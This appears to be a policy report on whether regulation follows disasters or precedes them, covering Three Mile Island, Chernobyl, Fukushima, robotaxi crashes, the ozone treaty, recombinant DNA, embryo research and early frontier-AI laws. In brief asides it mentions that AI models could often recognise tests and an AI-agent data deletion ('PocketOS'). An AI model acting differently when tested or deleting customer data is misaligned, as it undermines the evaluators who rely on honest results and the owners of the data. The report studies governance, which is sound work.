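### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

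In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. A few months later, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked them to send operators new instructions. The colleagues still hadn't sent them by March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the operators there made the same mistake. About half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes.

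A presidential commission issued its report that October, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, sets standards and compares results so that the managers of a badly run plant have to answer to their peers. The companies had good reason to watch one another, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

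Other governments asked for the American reports, and some sent observers, but they signed no treaty. The harm had stayed in Pennsylvania, and the accident looked like a problem for the United States to solve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the UN system, began offering voluntary safety reviews in 1982. In 1984 and 1985 it published non-binding guidelines on how governments should inform and help one another after an accident.

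A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Tests in 1983 had shown Soviet specialists that lowering the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly raise its power, but they had not corrected the design. The accident killed about 30 people within a few months, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands. The authorities evacuated around 116,000 people that year and resettled more than 200,000 later. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion.

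On September 26, five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help. Experts had drafted both in about four weeks that summer, working from the agency's earlier guidelines. Both apply only after something has gone wrong. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safe operation of reactors until 1994, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing one another's reports.

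Fukushima had perhaps the most specific warning. In 2008 the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant's defences were designed for less than six. The company asked for more research instead of building a higher wall, and gave the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami of March 11, 2011. More than 150,000 people left the area. Within six months of the accident, the IAEA's members agreed on a voluntary action plan, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator the next year. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 treaty, but the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and a conference in 2015 adopted a declaration instead.

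### Robotaxis

In December 2016, California told Uber that it needed a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Five days before the crash, a manager at Uber had emailed executives to complain about frequent accidents and badly trained drivers.

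Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death in Tempe, the first caused by a self-driving test car. The death may also have helped to prevent a federal law that most safety campaigners did not want. In 2017 the House had passed a bill that would have let companies put many more driverless cars on the road with exemptions from ordinary safety standards, and would have limited what states could require. A similar bill was waiting in the Senate. After Tempe, senators who considered the Senate bill too permissive had a stronger argument, and the bill never came to a vote.

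The main federal response came in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency used powers it already had, so Congress did not have to act. NHTSA was responding both to the Tempe crash and to its concern about Teslas crashing while their driver-assistance systems were on.

California had kept its permit requirement, so it could suspend Cruise's driverless service after a crash in October 2023. Two months earlier the state had allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had objected, having recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about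 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. On October 24 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports under the 2021 order, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The United States still has no federal statute on the safety of driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February, with Democrat Debbie Dingell withdrawing her sponsorship and voting against the draft. Members disagreed over how far it should override state and local rules, a dispute that was also a problem for oil-spill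 liability legislation before the Exxon Valdez spill.

Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that includes the first federal framework for them. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the bill would give the transport department two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to show, in a documented "safety case", that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reported that the committee's likely next chair, Rick Larsen, did not intend to start over, although critics say the bill would put untested vehicles on the road too quickly.

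Smaller failures continue to prompt regulatory proposals. Robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator, have driven through construction zones, failed to stop for school buses and obstructed emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a July bill on the obstruction of emergency crews. NHTSA is planning tests of how driverless cars behave on the road, which it hopes to finalize before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) notes that the agency has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. The agency wants more of them on the road, so the incidents are affecting the details of a policy whose direction was already set.

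### Five conditions for a response

Some writers on AI governance expect governments to come together after a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk apparent. A comparison of Chernobyl, the ozone treaty, Covid-19 and similar cases suggests that this usually happens only when a suitable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align and a solution is available. These five conditions concern international agreements, but most can also be tested against national laws.

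| Failure | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Solution available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | In part | US law in under nine months |
| Lion Air crash alone | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | In part | Advice to pilots |
| Both 737 MAX crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Grounding in days, US law in 21 months |
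| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | US reforms, no treaty |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Voluntary international plan |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Yes | Yes | No | No | In part | No federal statute |

An institution already existed in every case in the table, so that cannot explain the different results. Having one probably does affect how quickly states reach agreement. The IAEA already had the Soviet Union as a member, technical staff and a draft to work from, and Cold War rivals would probably not have agreed on two treaties in five months without it. Still, the World Health Organization was just as well established when Covid-19 arrived, and its members took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement.

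The two MAX crashes are the best evidence that a clear cause matters to how regulators respond. The aircraft, the fault and the regulator were the same both times. After the first crash, Boeing and others could blame the airline's maintenance and its pilots. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. The second crash also nearly doubled the death toll, so the clearer cause may not be the only reason they acted.

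Chernobyl caused harm across borders and Three Mile Island did not, which fits the list. Such harm matters much less for national law, although thalidomide's harm to foreign children changed American law after the American system had mostly kept the drug out.

Political alignment fits the results almost perfectly, but we should be suspicious of that fit because it is easy to assume, once a law has passed, that interests must have been aligned. Alignment is very difficult to recognise beforehand. In the summer of 1962, few observers would have said the Senate was aligned behind Kefauver. Alignment is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen with AI.

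The available solution is more useful, provided we don't expect it to match the failure. The 1938 bill lacked the vital clause and Kefauver's bill concerned prices, but both were ready, so legislators used and altered them. Legislators could likewise use a stalled bill on AI liability or testing to pass something its sponsors never proposed.

If AI agents differ from these cases, it will probably be because the cause of a failure is harder to establish. Investigators could trace the poison in the elixir to one company's solvent and the fallout to one reactor. The PocketOS deletion involved four companies. A much worse failure of that kind might stay at the Lion Air stage for a long time, with each firm blaming the others and no new rule.

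### What famous cases leave out

All of these failures except Tempe are well known partly because rules followed them, so they make regulation after a failure look more common than it is. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation now consider it commonplace for new statutes to follow crises. But anyone who starts from a statute and looks backwards will nearly always find some kind of crisis.

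The histories of the famous cases mention failures that led to no law. The 65 midair collisions from 1950 to 1955 produced no aviation agency. In 1937, while pressing Congress for a new drug law, the head of the FDA pointed out that Elixir Sulfanilamide was not the first such disaster. Dinitrophenol, a drug that had gone on sale some years earlier, had killed and blinded many people and was still doing so, and patients had died of liver damage from cinchophen, a painkiller. Copeland's bill was before Congress for much of that time, but those deaths did not get it passed.

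## When did evidence produce rules before a disaster?

In the 1970s and 1980s, governments restricted spray cans, gene-splicing experiments and research on human embryos before any victims had been identified. The rules ranged from a condition on research grants to a treaty that every country eventually joined.

### The ozone theory and the spray can

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn or poison people, so manufacturers used them widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, told the Senate that CFCs had passed all the usual industrial safety tests, but nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles above the earth.

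In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so winds carry them up to the stratosphere, which can take ten years. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The same chlorine can react with tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so when ozone is lost, more of that light reaches the ground. Molina and Rowland expected each 1% loss of ozone to cause 2% more skin cancer.

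In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) say the theory that CFCs destroy ozone gained acceptance quickly because scientists could test its parts separately. By late 1975, weather balloons had found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, and progressively less of them above about nine miles, as the theory implied. In laboratories, ultraviolet lamps split chlorine from the molecules. But nobody could detect a loss of ozone. Ozone levels vary by as much as 25% from day to day, and most scientists thought this variation would hide a loss of less than about 5%.

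The American Chemical Society complained that restrictions on CFCs would be the first regulation based entirely on an unverified prediction. In 1977, Congress nevertheless allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act on a prediction, authorising it to restrict CFCs in spray cans if they could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA banned most of these uses in 1978, although a National Research Council panel had recommended more study first. No one reported a large loss of ozone until 1985.

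The agency also considered banning CFCs as refrigerants but backed off, partly because manufacturers said they had no economical substitute. In 1980 it proposed a limit on total production instead. It received about 2,000 formal complaints, many from a coalition of some 500 companies, and never adopted the limit. The evidence was the same for both uses, since a CFC molecule does the same damage whether it comes from a deodorant or a refrigerator. The main difference was that spray cans were easy to do without, and their makers had begun switching to other propellants before the ban. Because the two cases were otherwise similar, the comparison suggests that how hard a product is to give up can matter more than the strength of the evidence against it.

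The evidence then seemed to weaken. The National Research Council forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16.5% in 1979, 6% to 12% in 1982, and 2% to 4% by 1984. Morone and Woodhouse point out that these figures combined chemistry with guesses about how much CFC the world would use, a subject on which chemists had no special expertise.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, according to a chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*. The convention provided for cooperation on research but required no cuts. The conference also passed a resolution setting 1987 as the target for a binding agreement. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on Benedick's memoir, recounts that European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic. It passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and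 the Netherlands.

Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade. None of the computer models had predicted such a drop. The news caused a worldwide sensation, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* mentions rumours of sheep going blind.

Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, treats the hole as a warning shot that created urgency after the chemical industry had successfully resisted regulation for ten years. But American companies had already failed to prevent regulation of spray cans by 1978, and diplomats had set their 1987 deadline before they heard of the hole. By contrast, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls the treaty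 an "immediate" global response to the 1974 warning, though it took 13 years.

The order of events supports something in between. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. NASA announced strong evidence of the link from research flights about two weeks later. During the negotiations, however, the hole had already shown that the reassuring forecasts could be badly wrong. Politically, it worked much like one of Birkland's focusing events, although it had developed over years.

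Industry's substitutes were less ready than some histories suggest. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The Option Space incorrectly says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives. American producers also preferred worldwide limits to further restrictions that applied only to them. The prospect of a treaty therefore encouraged work on substitutes, whose expected arrival made a treaty easier to accept.

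The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) reports that an internal White House cost-benefit analysis helped settle the dispute between US government departments. The analysis found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. President Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA, overruling opponents in the Cabinet.

The first version of the treaty was modest. Negotiations started with eight chemicals, according to an American negotiator's oral history collected by ADST, an organisation that interviews diplomats. Countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. David Fahey, who later co-chaired the treaty's scientific panel, told CPR News' *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that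 the 1987 agreement would only have slowed the damage, not prevented it.

But governments had designed the treaty to be revised. It required them to review the science at least every four years and let them tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without asking every national parliament to ratify the change. In 1990, after scientists had established the cause of the hole, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Theory alone was therefore enough for the spray-can ban and the negotiating timetable, but governments agreed to the full phase-out only after scientists had found and explained the hole. If the treaty had had to be final in 1987, it would probably have been too weak to save the ozone layer or too strict for governments to sign.

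The timing was also lucky. Benedick called the outcome "a near thing", and Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited good fortune more than good judgement. The treaty prevented a catastrophe but not all the damage. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the ozone hole still opens every year.

### Recombinant DNA and rules without a law

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and spread, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked researchers to postpone certain experiments of this kind, known as recombinant DNA research, until they understood the risks better. Researchers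 observed the pause voluntarily.

About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions that would allow most recombinant DNA research to resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited six types of experiment and required containment for the rest, with stricter measures for potentially more dangerous work. The riskiest permitted experiments needed laboratories with air locks and showers. Scientists also had to use bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory, so that they would be unlikely to harm anyone if they escaped.

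The public controversy came after the scientists had settled on these rules. In the summer of 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opposed a new Harvard laboratory and warned that it might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster". In 1977, members of Congress proposed 16 bills and held 25 hearings. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with powers to license and inspect laboratories and fine offenders. It passed in committee, but none of the bills reached the floor, and Kennedy eventually withdrew support from his own.

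By then scientists had test results to show Congress. Volunteers had swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, and all the bacteria died within a few days. Over two years, researchers had checked the stools of 64 people who worked with the strain and never found it. In a later experiment, scientists tried to create a dangerous organism by inserting a virus's DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. The NIH relaxed its guidelines four times between 1978 and 1982, and by the end they prohibited no type of experiment.

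Evidence therefore led an agency to issue rules and then helped to prevent a law. Morone and Woodhouse contrast this with nuclear power, which had similar opponents but a much longer dispute. They think most of the difference came from whether the risk could be tested. Nobody could directly test the chance of a catastrophic meltdown, so each side could keep believing its own estimate.

Critics said instead that scientists had expressed doubts freely while they expected to make the rules themselves, then stopped when outsiders threatened to do so. The NIH was also overseeing research that it funded, and it added representatives of public interest groups to its advisory committee only in 1978, when the controversy was already fading. Morone and Woodhouse fairly answer the charge that self-interest silenced dissent by noting that nuclear scientists had continued to disagree in public even though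 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar had defined the question too narrowly, and the guidelines' apparent success does not answer that complaint. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The meeting focused on whether a microbe might escape from a laboratory and make people ill, a question that microbiologists were well placed to answer and seem to have answered correctly. But in the same years, the Soviet Union was beginning a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, which laboratory containment rules could not have addressed. A narrow question is easier to settle with evidence, so the narrow agenda may also be part of why the guidelines worked.

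Even then, a government could regulate the research by law, as Cambridge did. The city convened a panel of ordinary residents, who heard evidence for several months and recommended allowing the research with a few precautions beyond those in the NIH guidelines. The city made these recommendations law. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and private companies complied voluntarily.

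### The Warnock committee and embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. The technique had harmed nobody, but scientists could now study human embryos outside the womb, and Britain had no law on what they could do with them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren.

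The committee reported in July 1984. It recommended that Parliament create a licensing authority and make it a crime to keep an embryo alive for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that point, and after it the embryo can no longer split into twins. The law needed a clear limit, and days are easy to count. Warnock did not claim that biology had revealed when a human life begins to matter. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research.

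Parliament nearly did the opposite of what the committee recommended. In February 1985, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have effectively banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because opponents used up the available time. Only one Warnock proposal became law quickly, a ban on commercial surrogacy that Parliament passed that July. Even then, a scandal six months earlier had sped it up, over a British woman whom an agency had paid to carry a baby for a foreign couple.

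Supporters of embryo research used the delay well. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit. It had been running for five years when Parliament returned to the subject. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited diseases that affect boys. The Commons then voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law in November, created a statutory licensing authority and included the 14-day limit.

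The inquiry's main proposals took more than six years to become law, and the evidence that helped persuade Parliament was largely about benefits. The disagreement was moral, so no test could have settled it as tests settled whether laboratory bacteria survive in the gut. Warnock offered a workable compromise that politicians could defend. It also restricted researchers very little, because in 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days, and no team came close until 2016.

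### Ignored warnings and false alarms

In most well-documented cases, early warnings did not lead to prompt action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has 14 case studies of hazards such as radiation, which was first reported to cause injuries in 1896. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave the first clear warning about asbestos in 1898, when she reported that its dust harmed workers. Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999.

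The European Environment Agency's explanation is that the costs of prevention are usually definite, immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. A second volume from the agency, *Costs, justice and innovation*, adds that policymakers often respond to a warning only after someone has estimated the cost of inaction. The 1987 White House analysis of CFCs fits that pattern. The agency accepts that some harms were impossible to foresee.

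We cannot use these cases to estimate how often warnings are right, because the editors chose hazards they already knew were real. An official in 1898 would not have known which warnings to believe. The agency also concedes that most chapter authors took part in the events they described and had strong views about them. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related chemicals. The editors include that chapter among the cases where governments acted too late, which is reasonable if we count from 1974, although most people consider the Montreal Protocol the great success of environmental diplomacy.

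The editors had invited industry to submit cases in which precautions proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, many of them cited by critics of environmental regulation. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had restricted or otherwise acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), a chapter in the agency's second volume, lists all 88 with a verdict on each.

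| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The issue was a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

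The false-alarm rate is one in eight if we count only the real risks and the false alarms. Dividing the 4 false alarms by all 88 cases gives about 5%, but that is misleading because the total includes 32 cases where nobody knows whether the alarm was false and 11 where there was no regulation that could have been mistaken. Even the one-in-eight rate applies only to a collection of other people's complaints, not to regulation in general.

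Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the study labels many uncertain risks as real and, among other errors, treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. The list gives some support to this criticism, since it includes monosodium glutamate among the real risks although the FDA classes it as generally safe. The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm, because it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are few.

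Only two of the four cases they accept also involved restrictions on a product: saccharin and the slow approval of irradiated food. The other two were a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned and a vaccination campaign against swine flu. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are not among the 88, though they may well fit the definition, since the government acted against a risk that scientists later judged to be negligible. If so, one of the most admired examples of early regulation was partly a false alarm. The guidelines did little lasting damage because the NIH relaxed them within a few years.

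The swine flu campaign shows the risk of acting on too little evidence in a way that is hard to undo. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign in December, after reports of a rare nerve disorder that was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. Compensation and legal costs probably came to about $100 million, roughly what the federal government had spent on the campaign itself.

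### Learning from error without a disaster

Storing the vaccine would have allowed time to learn more, as Morone and Woodhouse recommend. They asked why dangerous civilian technologies had not yet caused a catastrophe in the United States. People normally improve complicated policies through trial and error, which works well only if the errors are bearable and the results appear fairly soon. A reactor accident could be unbearable, and CFCs met neither condition, because their damage would be global and take decades to reverse.

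A study of five areas of regulation found that officials had developed ways to make trial and error safer. They first limited how bad a mistake could be, and erred on the side of caution while they knew little. They then tested the most serious risks first and watched what happened in practice. As they learned more, they tightened or relaxed the precautions. The NIH followed this sequence most completely. The EPA followed part of it by banning spray cans, which reduced the possible damage at low cost while research continued.

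This is good advice, but the evidence that it prevented catastrophes is limited. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that the country might have been lucky, or that some harm had yet to appear. None of their five areas had suffered an American catastrophe when they wrote, so they could not compare regulators who followed the strategy and avoided disaster with regulators who ignored it and suffered one. They also deliberately left out party politics and interest groups. They explain how an agency can learn safely, but say much less about why a legislature would let it start.

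That omission may have affected their forecast. Writing before the Montreal Protocol, they thought international action to protect the ozone layer was necessary but improbable. They knew the treaty's scientific basis well and knew that governments planned to meet in 1987, but they did not foresee how quickly the ozone hole, the position of American industry and a few determined officials would change the politics.

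### What the successes had in common

Four features recur in the successful cases, though some explain the results better than others. One is that people had something they could measure. Scientists could track CFCs into the stratosphere and feed laboratory bacteria to volunteers, and the 14-day limit on embryo research set a measurable boundary in a moral dispute. Measurement makes a danger harder to dispute, but it doesn't make anyone willing to pay to remove it. By 1930, a British government survey had found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined, yet Britain went on using asbestos for most of the century.

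The successful cases also had a body whose judgement most politicians accepted, such as the National Research Council or the Warnock committee. Often it helped most by turning scattered findings into a proposal. Lawmakers and regulators did not always follow the advice, however. MPs voted for Powell's bill seven months after Warnock reported, and the EPA banned spray cans sooner than the National Research Council advised.

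The best-supported of the four is an alternative that requires little sacrifice. Spray cans had one and refrigerators did not, although the evidence against both was identical. Biologists could continue most of their experiments with weakened bacteria, and embryologists gave up only work that was not yet possible. Morone and Woodhouse also studied global warming. The scientific warning was already serious in the 1980s, but no government had gone beyond research because the remedy meant burning less coal and oil.

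Finally, most of the rules could be revised. This let governments tighten the Montreal Protocol and the NIH relax its guidelines. It probably also made agreement easier, because nobody had to accept that the first version was right. The 14-day limit is a partial exception, since Parliament fixed it in statute and left it unchanged for decades, while the licensing authority decided individual applications.

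These features come from only a handful of cases, so they are better treated as suggestions than requirements. If the lesson about cost holds for AI agents, evidence gathered before a disaster will have the most effect on uses that companies can give up or replace cheaply. A proposal to make agents ask before deleting a customer's data should then face much less resistance than a proposal to withhold a developer's most profitable model, even if the evidence for both is equally strong.

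## Which AI rules were made before any major failure?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws on the most capable AI models before any of those models had caused a disaster. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on them also came before any disaster. Some legislators mentioned smaller harms that AI had already done, but these rules mostly concern events that had not happened. California's and New York's laws, for instance, address incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

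### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

The evidence at this stage was mostly expert warnings. An analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened with a statement from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who described risks ranging from deeper inequality to losing control of AI systems. Most legislators found the case strong enough. According to Bustamante, the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 in August. The Senate then approved the amended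 version 30 to 9. By then, Wiener had taken some of the industry's advice and removed a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, all on what he called specific, known risks. In a California Senate press release, Wiener rejected the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked evidence and said leading AI experts had helped write it.

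Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection cannot have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same limitation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. In the veto message, Newsom pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom may have sincerely wanted better evidence and also wanted to avoid a fight with a major local industry, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence mattered.

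### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The study was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it argued that good evidence for a policy doesn't have to come from past harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

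The report also listed what had changed since the veto, drawing heavily on the developers' safety documents. OpenAI had rated its models as medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. There was also new evidence that models could often recognize tests, so the results might understate the danger.

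Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. Some experts thought such harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favoured rules that would produce more evidence: public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation.

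Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he added the disclosure rules in July, a month after the report came out. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, before those rules were added, so that vote is weak evidence of support for them. The Assembly approved the final version 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. In its announcement, the California Governor's Office (2025) presented the report as part of the law's background.

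The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists several provisions that were in the first bill but not the second. The table combines that list with the Senate's analysis.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown | No requirement |
| Release | Barred if the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
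| Outside checks | Annual independent audit | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The evidence of danger was stronger in 2025 than in 2024, yet the law was weaker, so the strength of the evidence probably didn't determine how strict the law was. More likely, the report made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill, and the cost to developers determined which bill he could sign. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that it required little compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but trade groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce did not. Low cost had similarly helped the ban on spray cans.

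Writing a voluntary practice into law still makes a difference, because a company can quietly abandon a safety plan it adopted by choice. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its plan and can be fined for not following it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build evidence for later regulation.

California was slower to act on the report's advice about third-party evaluation. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, credits the expert panel with the idea.

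### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025. The original version prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the bargaining that followed. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

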